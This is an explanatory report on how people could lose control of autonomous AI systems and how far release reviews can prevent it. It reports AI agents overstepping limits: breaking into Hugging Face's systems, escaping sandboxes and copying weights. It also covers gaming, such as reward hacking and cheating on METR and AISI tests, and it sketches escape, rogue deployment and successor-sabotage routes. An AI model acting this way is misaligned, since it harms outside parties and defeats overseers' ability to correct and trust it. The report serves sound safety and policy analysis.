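# Loss of control over autonomous AI systems, and how far controlling model releases can prevent it

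## How an AI model gets from training to the public

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop it. Researchers have worried about this for decades, though for most of that time nobody could build the machines they worried about. By 2026, companies were selling AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, unreleased models had caused serious incidents, and the United States government had begun to review the most capable models before their public release.

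A review of that kind is a release control, meaning any rule or decision that delays, limits or sets conditions on making a model available. It applies at one point in a model's life, so how much it can do about loss of control depends on what happens before and after that point.

### Weights, agents and safeguards

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, each of which sets the strength of a connection in a network loosely inspired by the brain. Algorithms, rather than people, set the weights during training, as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes. In pre-training, the developer (the company or laboratory that trains the model) feeds the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands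 of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a correct answer in mathematics, and penalizes bad ones.

A leading AI system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build from scratch but almost nothing to copy, and anyone with a copy of its weights and enough chips can run it.

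A model by itself only turns input into output. It becomes an agent when somebody sets it up to take actions over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI released in September 2026, is convenient to follow from training to release because OpenAI published an unusual amount about its history. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an agent that updates customer records, installs and tests software, and asks its user questions while continuing with work that doesn't depend on the answers. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions unless the decision is consequential.

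Safeguards are measures that restrict what a model can do. Some are built into the model's weights, as when post-training teaches it to refuse requests for help with a break-in. Safeguards outside the model include filters on inputs and outputs, limits on who has access, barriers between the model and the internet, and monitoring, increasingly by software that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. A developer can quickly switch off the outside safeguards, and can also train a version of the model that never refuses, so systems with the same model name can behave very differently.

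### Training and testing

During training, the developer repeatedly saves the model's weights. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is a model that someone with access to the file can run. Anthropic calls these copies snapshots. Developers report how they tested a model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview also mentions a "helpful only" version with no safeguards, which Anthropic used in some of its risk tests. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts who can open them, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). At this stage only the developer's research staff and their automated systems run the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists.

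A model already acts as an agent during reinforcement learning on practical tasks, because it repeatedly runs code and uses tools. People can't watch all of this themselves. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that until the summer of 2026 it did not monitor every training run in which a model had tools. It changed this after agents under test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol,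 Astra's predecessor. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm of the most serious kind is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which may partly explain why OpenAI did not monitor every run before.

Developers often test models with their safeguards removed, because testing only the guarded version shows how well the safeguards work but little about what would happen if they failed. OpenAI ran Astra without the safeguards used in the customer version on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because older flaws may have appeared in the model's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws,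 as the company reported in *Path to Astra* (2026).

A model can take harmful actions on real systems during a test like this. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were also taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, the safeguards existed but did not apply where the model was running.

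Some outsiders take part in testing. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to external groups, including government organizations, to examine it for several dangers, such as loss of control.

### Internal use

The developer's own staff usually start working with a model well before any customer does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how this internal use differs from public use. Companies accept weaker safeguards because the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers. They may also give the model permissions that no customer's chatbot gets, such as permission to edit experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. A model with those permissions can affect how its successors turn out.

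Both companies have added a test before internal use. In February 2026, Anthropic for the first time held back a model, an early version of Mythos Preview, from general use by staff for 24 hours while a team tested it for signs of misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend. The model passed, and staff began to use it on February 24. Anthropic says the test missed the most worrying behavior, which it discovered only during the monitored use that followed. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass a similar test before internal use, then restricts them for an initial period before staff can use them more widely as coding agents.

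At this point, the developer largely decides how much outsiders know. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview on April 7, six weeks after staff had started using the model. OpenAI was quicker with Astra. On August 7, almost four weeks before release, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in the model. Under the company's safety policy, that level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily" informed the administration of its plan to delay the release. If a developer discloses nothing, outsiders can learn little. As Kwon and Casper point out, a model on the market leaves traces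 in user reports, outside research and press coverage, which a model in internal use does not.

Some models are never released. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems would appear inside companies first and that a growing number might only ever be used there. At least one case now resembles this, and it involved harm outside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not named, played a key role in the Hugging Face breach and that OpenAI has since deactivated it.

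### Preview, general release and updates

In a preview, selected organizations outside the developer use the model for their own work. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to partners that maintain important software, under terms that limit them to cybersecurity. It decided against a general release largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Astra's preview was much shorter. OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organizations on September 3, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers due to get access within days. Sometimes a government requests the preview, as the US government did before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 that way in June 2026, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

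The publicly released version has the most safeguards against misuse. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard version will review code for security problems and fix them, but it won't write a working demonstration of an attack, even for people defending their own systems. OpenAI initially limited more advanced work to a small group of testers. Classifiers (small models that sort acceptable activity from suspect activity) check Astra's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and they can stop a task partway through. OpenAI first used this safeguard internally, then extended it to customers. Kwon and Casper's contrast between strict protections outside the company and looser ones inside therefore probably fits Astra less well than it fits earlier models.

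A model's development continues after its public launch. On September 29, almost four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI added an appendix to its system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model and give it a new way of acting in the world. The company later presented an improved version in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The next round of training can also be under way before the current model is released. OpenAI had restarted a large training run on August 28, six days before Astra's public launch.

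### Hosted and open-weight models

Astra and Mythos Preview are hosted models, which means that the weights stay on machines the developer or its cloud partners control, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can therefore withdraw a model after releasing it. On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to remove them from public access, as the Center for American Progress describes. Withdrawal cuts off customers, but the developer keeps the weights and can still run the model.

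Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as those published by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Once people have copies, the developer can't recall them, repair them or see what they are doing. Anyone with a copy can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. A release control on an open-weight model therefore has to work before the weights are published.

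Theft of the weights would have much the same effect, at least for the thief. Weights also matter for loss of control, because a model that could access its own weights might copy itself somewhere its developer could not shut it down. When an early version of Mythos Preview escaped a closed test environment, Anthropic stressed that the model had shown no ability to access its own weights, which it would have needed to run fully independently of the company.

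### What "deployment" means

Writers on AI policy use the word "deployment" to mean different things. Bengio and colleagues count internal use as one form of deployment and use "model release" only for making a model accessible to others. Stix and colleagues examined over 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release.

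Under California's SB 53 (2025), deploying a model means making it available to a third party, and access mainly for evaluation does not count, so a company that keeps a model to itself never deploys it. Separate clauses require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Some duties in both laws depend on whether a developer uses a model "extensively" in-house, and Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines the word. They read the EU's AI Act as covering internal use, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but nobody has tested this reading. A federal bill from September 2025,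 by contrast, would forbid only non-compliant deployment "outside the custody of the developer".

Two people who agree that deployment should require a safety review can therefore have quite different policies in mind. From here on, *release* means making a model available to anyone outside its developer, as a service or as downloadable weights. *Internal use* means the developer's own use, including research and testing. A preview for a handful of partners counts as a release, but access for outside evaluators, as in California, does not.

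### Three kinds of risk

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with a model's help, as when criminals use one to break into a hospital's network. An ordinary malfunction is a failure that the people in charge can notice, stop and repair, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. Loss of control begins when they can no longer reliably notice, stop and repair failures, though exact definitions vary. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a kind of malfunction, and it is hard to separate from the ordinary kind, because the classification of an agent's reckless act may depend on how quickly somebody can intervene.

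These risks don't all begin at the same stage. Unless a model is stolen, outsiders can't misuse it until it is released. A malfunction or a loss of control can happen whenever the model is running and has the means to act. When OpenAI prepared Astra, it planned separately for malicious users and for unauthorized actions by the model itself, and it noted that the model's own actions were a danger during internal development as well as after release. If a model can be dangerous during training, testing, internal use and public release, how much can a check at one of those stages achieve?

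## What counts as losing control, and how it could happen

How much controlling releases can achieve depends partly on which events count as losing control. No one has ever seen a permanent, worldwide loss of control, but there are already cases if it's enough that an agent ignores its instructions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) mentions a coding agent that wiped a company's live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing.

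Researchers looked for a definition of "loss of control" in other safety-critical industries and didn't find a usable one. Even within aviation, the phrase can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path or that a remote pilot can't command a drone. AI researchers and officials have therefore written their own definitions. These differ on whether the AI has to intend anything, how long the loss has to last, whether it has to be irreversible and how much harm it has to cause.

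### The main definitions

In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems coming to "operate outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". If thieves steal a model and run it for their own purposes, the developer has lost control of that copy but the thieves have it, so the theft alone doesn't qualify. Nor does an agent that somebody could easily switch off. The definition sets no minimum for damage or duration and doesn't mention intent, but Bengio and colleagues discuss only severe cases in which a system actively undermines oversight. They set aside passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions or other important functions that their own control weakens.

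The 2025 edition of the same report required "no clear path to regaining control". The change matters because a path can be clear but require greater sacrifices than anyone is willing to make.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, keeps the older phrase and covers both passive and active loss. People may cede control, or AI systems may undermine it "in pursuit of their own goals", so only the active cases involve something like intent. The previous edition, *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), gave artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans) as its example of a system that might escape control. The 2026 edition drops that example and adds that people may deliberately release highly autonomous agents,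 a cause that involves no disobedience.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, uses a definition that is much easier to meet. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes a situation in which "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". This definition does not require permanence, scale or intent. Someone whose stop command works nine times out of ten doesn't have reliable control, even on the nine occasions when it works. The panel separately mentions "severe" loss of control, which it does not predict, so it evidently sees loss of control as a matter of degree.

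The definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is close to the UN's. It describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). Because it includes "modify", it also covers cases where a developer can turn a model off but can't train a bad habit out of it. Stix and colleagues think the Code's wording arguably covers some systems already on the market, such as an agent that cheats on a test when its user wanted the task done. They think it implausible that the International AI Safety Report's wording covers any current system.

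*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) adds a time limit, which none of these definitions includes. It considers AI that a developer uses internally and that makes changes to code, infrastructure, testing and deployment. The developer has lost control when its staff can't "reliably constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" those changes "within the time window required to prevent serious organisational or societal harms". On this view, a stop button that takes an hour to work may be adequate for an agent that tidies documents but too slow for one that controls a network. Auditing and reversing matter too, because halting an agent isn't enough if the company can't find out what it changed. The definition doesn't require intent or permanence, and serious harm to the company alone is enough.

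Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on defense, applies a similar test to military operations. In its hypothetical example, an operator suspends an AI system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the suspension, but another agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them. The operator has lost control of that operation, whether or not any software's disobedience was intentional.

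Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four existing definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. They plotted these 12 by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). A *deviation* does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. They set the boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, adapted from a $1 billion threshold that the US government used in 2011 to decide which cyberattacks on data counted as national events.

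The scheme's definitions are more convincing than its graph. Stix and colleagues use economic cost as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, and because the scenarios include little information about persistence, they give each one the same figure on both axes. The graph therefore measures only economic cost. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, so none of them counts as a deviation. The scheme covers ordinary malfunctions as well as misalignment, regardless of intent. Stix and colleagues leave out the gradual loss of human influence because they consider it too uncertain. The three terms are still useful because they let people discuss a small loss of control without implying that the world is about to end.

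Most of these definitions leave out intent, but intent affects what people should do next. The UN panel, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, explains that when a traditional system gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or has misunderstood a request, making it more competent often helps. But when a capable system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions, greater competence can make matters worse. "Goal" here describes a pattern of behavior and needn't imply that the system has feelings or wishes.

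Bengio and colleagues note that a person might also instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe AI systems should be free of it. The system would at first be following that person's instructions, and would be outside everyone's control only once that person could no longer stop it.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a trading firm's program malfunctions and loses $2 billion in ten minutes, before an employee cuts its connection to the market. Bengio and colleagues would not count this as a loss of control, because the program isn't a general-purpose AI system and the employee regained control at almost no cost. Their definition concerns recovering control, so it doesn't matter whether the firm can recover the money. Whether the case meets the UN wording is debatable, since the firm did stop the program. Carlucci and colleagues wrote their definition for AI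 companies, but if it were applied to a trading firm, this would clearly be a loss of control, because the staff could not stop the program within the minutes that mattered.

Stix and colleagues' scheme doesn't classify this case clearly. A loss of $2 billion is above their threshold, which suggests a bounded loss of control, but the program is easy to contain because one employee can disconnect it, which suggests a deviation. If the firm had lost $1 billion, the event would clearly be a deviation, even though the program would have been no easier to contain. The size of a loss is a reasonable way to decide whether a government should care about an event, but a poor way to decide whether anyone was in control.

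Suppose that agents work undetected for days on machines their developer never meant them to reach, before staff discover them and shut them down. The Hugging Face breach was roughly like this, except that the UN panel dates the agents' activity from May to July 2026. If shutting the agents down turns out to be easy, Bengio and colleagues' definition excludes the case. But nobody could have known this while the agents were active, because they might have made themselves impossible to shut down. A definition based on irreversibility is therefore useful in hindsight, but it doesn't help engineers decide whether to raise the alarm while the agents are still running.

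The UN definition fits this case better, since people can't reliably constrain agents that they don't know about. However, the panel's summary of its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, presents the breach as a warning of "one possible route" to loss of control, not as an instance of it. For Carlucci and colleagues, whether the breach counts would depend on whether staff could still have prevented serious harm when they found the agents.

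The last case involves no misbehavior. A government agency gave its benefits casework to an AI system years ago. The off switch works, but the caseworkers have left, so using it would leave millions of people unpaid. That would be "extremely costly," which meets half of Bengio and colleagues' definition, but they set such passive cases aside. Casper and Mindermann include passively ceded control, although one could object that the agency has a clear, if slow, way to regain control by hiring and training new caseworkers. Stix and colleagues' scheme covers the case only if some identifiable disaster follows.

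If the agency can't do without its AI system, it hasn't necessarily lost control of it. No country could do without its electricity grid, and engineers still control that. The agency is dependent on the system but in control of it if managers can check its decisions, change its rules and see the changes take effect. If nobody is left who knows the work well enough to notice a wrong decision, the managers can control the system only by switching it off, which they dare not do.

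The UN panel's wording fits these cases best, provided that "reliably" includes being in time. From here on, *loss of control* has that meaning, whether the loss lasts ten minutes or forever. By this definition, the trading firm briefly lost control, and the developer of the unseen agents lost it for days. The agency has lost it if its managers can no longer check the casework. Because the definition is broad, knowing that people have lost control of an AI reveals little about how bad things are. That also depends on how much damage the system can do and whether people can get control back.

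### Criticality, access and permissions

According to Bengio and colleagues, a severe loss of control would require an AI system that has the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to do so, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, says that in the Hugging Face breach, a real system had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

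People have the most direct influence over the environment. Bengio and colleagues divide it into criticality, access and permissions. Criticality is the importance of whatever the AI system interacts with, such as a power grid or a cloud computing platform. Access means the channels and resources through which the system can affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are the actions it is authorized to take, such as running code, opening accounts or moving money. An agent may have access to a company's payment system but no permission to approve payments. A customer service chatbot and an agent that manages cloud servers may run on the same model, but only the agent has an opportunity to create new computing resources for itself.

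Stix and colleagues use a similar scheme and recommend giving an AI system only the permissions that its task needs. They focus on factors outside the system, such as permissions, partly because they think the roles of capability and propensity are too poorly understood to act on. They also warn that future systems might manipulate badly informed users into granting them more permissions.

Release greatly increases the number of environments in which a model runs, and customers then make many of the decisions about access and permissions. But some of the riskiest environments are inside the developer. Stix and colleagues list AI research among their high-stakes settings, alongside the military and critical infrastructure. Carlucci and colleagues consider the risk especially acute when an AI can change its developer's code and infrastructure, and potentially the processes that train and test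 it. An AI company may therefore rank high on all three factors before it has any customers.

Researchers describe many ways people could lose control of autonomous AI systems. The four below cover much of that range, and they differ in where release controls could interrupt them.

### A rogue deployment inside the developer

A rogue deployment is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It would probably begin with ordinary permissions. A developer lets agents start jobs on its computers to speed up research. One of them then starts work that nobody asked for, perhaps because training has left it with an aim of its own or because it has misunderstood its task. Nobody notices, because monitoring doesn't cover that activity or because the alarm goes to someone who is busy. The agents can then continue as long as the job runs. They don't need money or a stolen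 copy of the weights, since they are already using the developer's chips and model.

Carlucci and colleagues studied how such controls might fail at an imaginary AI company, pieced together from real companies' public documents. They assumed the company had many sensible protections, including automated monitoring, restricted environments for at least some agents, and human review of code. Even so, a 30-minute monitoring delay could be long relative to how fast agents act, and human reviewers would examine only a minority of cases in depth. The public documents named someone with the authority to expand a model's use, but nobody with the authority to reduce it. They also mentioned a power to pause or restrict agents, but not who held it.

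These are gaps in what companies publish, and they may have been filled internally. OpenAI has since explained when it expects staff to pause an activity after an alarm. Carlucci and colleagues concede that other analysts could reach different findings from the same documents. But outsiders can't judge a control without knowing who is supposed to use it.

The decisive step is unauthorized work that nobody notices. It happens before release, and the model involved may never be released. At first, people can easily reverse this loss of control, because the developer owns the machines and can shut them down when it finds out. A rogue deployment is dangerous because of what the agents might do before then, such as copying the weights or interfering with the monitoring.

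### Escape with a copy of the weights

A developer can't cut off an agent that has copied its own weights out of the developer's network. To copy them, the agent would first have to gain access to the weights, which developers protect partly by limiting how much data can leave their networks. It would then need computers to run on, a way to pay for them, and a way past obstacles such as cloud companies' identity checks. To survive discovery, it would probably also have to make more copies, so that no single company or government could shut them all down.

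In at least one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues describe, a model given the opportunity copied what researchers had presented as its own weights to a new server. This demonstrated one step in an artificial setting. Running costs may be less of an obstacle than they seem. Casper and Mindermann cite Conway and Moltbook, two projects built around autonomous agents, as evidence that existing agents can earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation. They report a credible fear among scientists that some AI systems may soon behave like an invasive species on the internet.

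For a hosted model, the decisive step is when a copy leaves the developer's control. This could happen before or after release, because the weights exist from the first days of training. Release gives the model many more users and tasks, and so perhaps more chances for this to happen, but agents inside the company are likely to face fewer barriers to the weights than any customer's chatbot.

Anyone can set up an agent with an open-weight model, give the agent money and a goal, and leave it alone, so the model doesn't need to escape. This is the deliberate human decision that Casper and Mindermann have in mind, and it's the clearest case in which a release is the decisive step. Whoever starts the agent controls it at first, but loses control later if it spreads to machines they can't reach or if they forget about it.

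### Sabotage of the next model

Developers increasingly use AI to build AI. A model may write the code that trains its successor, select the training data, grade the successor's answers or help test it for safety. Suppose the older model is misaligned and makes a change that gives its successor similar aims, or that weakens a test which would have revealed them. Human reviewers approve the change because it looks harmless. The successor then passes its tests, and because it's more capable, staff trust it with more of the next round of work.

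This can happen even when reviewers are careful. Carlucci and colleagues point out that reviewers judge code changes one at a time, while the danger may lie in the combined effect of many changes. They consider the loss of human control over a company's own code and infrastructure the type of loss most distinctive of internal AI use, and they think it could develop without any single dramatic failure. Casper and Mindermann add that when AI systems oversee other AI systems, even in safety testing, staff may struggle to verify the oversight.

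A developer could have a working off switch for both models and not know that it should use it. Catching the older model wouldn't undo the damage either. The developer would have to work out what it had altered, and might need to discard the successor and retrain from an earlier checkpoint. This is why Carlucci and colleagues' "audit" and "reverse" matter so much here.

The sabotage happens before the successor is released, although its effects may appear only later, when the successor is running in thousands of companies. A government reviewer who examines the successor just before release could in principle catch the problem. But the successor may behave well under examination, and the reviewer might rely partly on test results that the older model helped to produce.

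### Gradual handover through released products

Casper and Mindermann, citing Kulveit and colleagues, also describe a slow route called *gradual disempowerment*, in which AI systems gain increasing economic, cultural and governmental influence until people can no longer meaningfully control their own institutions. Barrett and colleagues distinguish this kind of accumulating loss from a decisive loss, which is a quick and open takeover.

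The benefits agency shows how this might happen. A company or public body adopts an AI product because it does a job better or more cheaply than the staff do. It keeps some people to check the results, but fewer as errors become rare. New employees never learn the work. Other organizations do the same, and soon their systems negotiate with each other faster than anyone can follow. Each organization could in theory go back to using staff, but one that did so alone would fall behind its competitors. People may eventually be unable to direct the institutions they depend on, although nobody decided that this should happen.

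Control can be lost even if no product is misaligned. Barrett and colleagues stress that an AI can do exactly what it was trained to do and still contribute to a hazard, because the hazard can arise from how the parts of a larger system interact. Testing each product before release would therefore find nothing wrong.

Sceptics reasonably reply that societies have handed work to machines many times and have usually kept the ability to regulate or replace them. AI may differ because it can take over the checking and the decisions as well as the work. If people keep those for themselves, gradual handover may be no worse than ordinary dependence on technology. The organizations that use AI and the governments that regulate them make that choice long after a release review has ended.

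These routes can overlap. For example, a rogue deployment might steal the weights, and a sabotaged model might later become a product that many institutions depend on. Sorting the routes by their decisive step still shows where a release control would have to act.

| Route | Decisive step | Before or after release? |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue deployment inside the developer | Agents begin unauthorized work and nobody notices | Before release, or without any release |
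| Escape with a copy of the weights | A copy leaves the developer's control | Hosted model: before or after release. Open-weight model: the release itself |
| Sabotage of the next model | A harmful change enters the successor's training or testing | Before the successor's release |
| Gradual handover | Institutions lose the ability to check the AI's work or take it back | After release |

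## The argument that autonomous AI could escape human control

Apart from gradual handover, these routes usually begin with an AI system doing something that nobody asked for, and they continue because people don't notice or can't stop it. The argument that this will happen has five premises:

1. AI systems will act alone on long tasks.
2. Some of them will pursue aims that their developers did not intend.
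3. Some of those systems will be able to defeat attempts to correct or stop them.
4. People will give them the access they need to do so.
5. Competition between developers will shorten the time in which safeguards could catch up.

If all five hold, people will probably lose control of some AI systems, and the loss could be severe. Gradual handover needs a separate argument, because it can happen even if every system follows its instructions.

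### Premise 1: acting alone on long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of autonomy. It pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the humans took. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a task that would take a human expert two hours. People often misread this as meaning that the agent can work alone for two hours. When the agent succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the human.

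GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was running short of hard tasks and described any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the update METR published in November, used much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

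Specialists did not expect models to improve this fast. In a spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that the longest horizon at a stricter 80% success rate would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

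A computer can check the answers to METR's original tasks, which makes them tidier than most paid work. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the agent's work on each project is at least as good as a professional's, as The Decoder describes in *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

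Agents can also direct other agents. An Anthropic engineer asked a later model, Fable 5.2, to design a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

The result that bears most directly on control came on December 1, 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practicing attacks. AISI had reported that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of its easier ranges, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's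 *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models received only a goal, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports several caveats from AISI. The models ran without their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error let the models start further inside than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models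 could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

Critics of this premise think benchmarks overstate what the models can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favor tasks a machine can mark, while real work is messier. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support him. By October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If agents succeed about half the time at that length, their time horizon on OpenAI's real work is at most a tenth of the working week METR estimated. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful,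 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These are good reasons to distrust forecasts that simply extend METR's curve. They weaken the premise less, because it doesn't require agents that could hold down a job. OpenAI's success rate on those tasks was 23% in March, so it doubled in seven months even on messy work. And much of what an agent would need to do to evade control, such as writing code and breaking into computers, is checkable work, the kind models do best. The first premise has already been observed to hold for work on computers.

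### Premise 2: pursuing unintended aims

In June 2026 METR failed to produce a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some of the tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Cheating of this sort is an example of reward hacking, earning a high score without doing what the developer intended. It happens because reinforcement learning can reward only what the grader measures, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. If a model finds a way to pass the tests without solving the problem, training strengthens that behavior too.

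Clark and Amodei (2016) described an early case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. OpenAI had trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race but scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

Recent cases look more like passing off flawed work as good. On an architecture project from the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building even though its 3D model was flawed. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing human evaluators with AI judges, the judges gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high, according to The Decoder. A developer who trained a model with judges like these would reward it for hiding flaws in its work.

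By July 2026, AISI had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks on software that other people depend on in its simulations, and had done so more often than OpenAI's previous models.

#### Is it only sloppy training?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still see reward hacking as a bug that engineers can fix, not a sign of malice. The boat program did what its training rewarded, and the fix was to reward something else. Tests of Anthropic's recent models offer some support for this view. The company gave them more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net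 Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier models.

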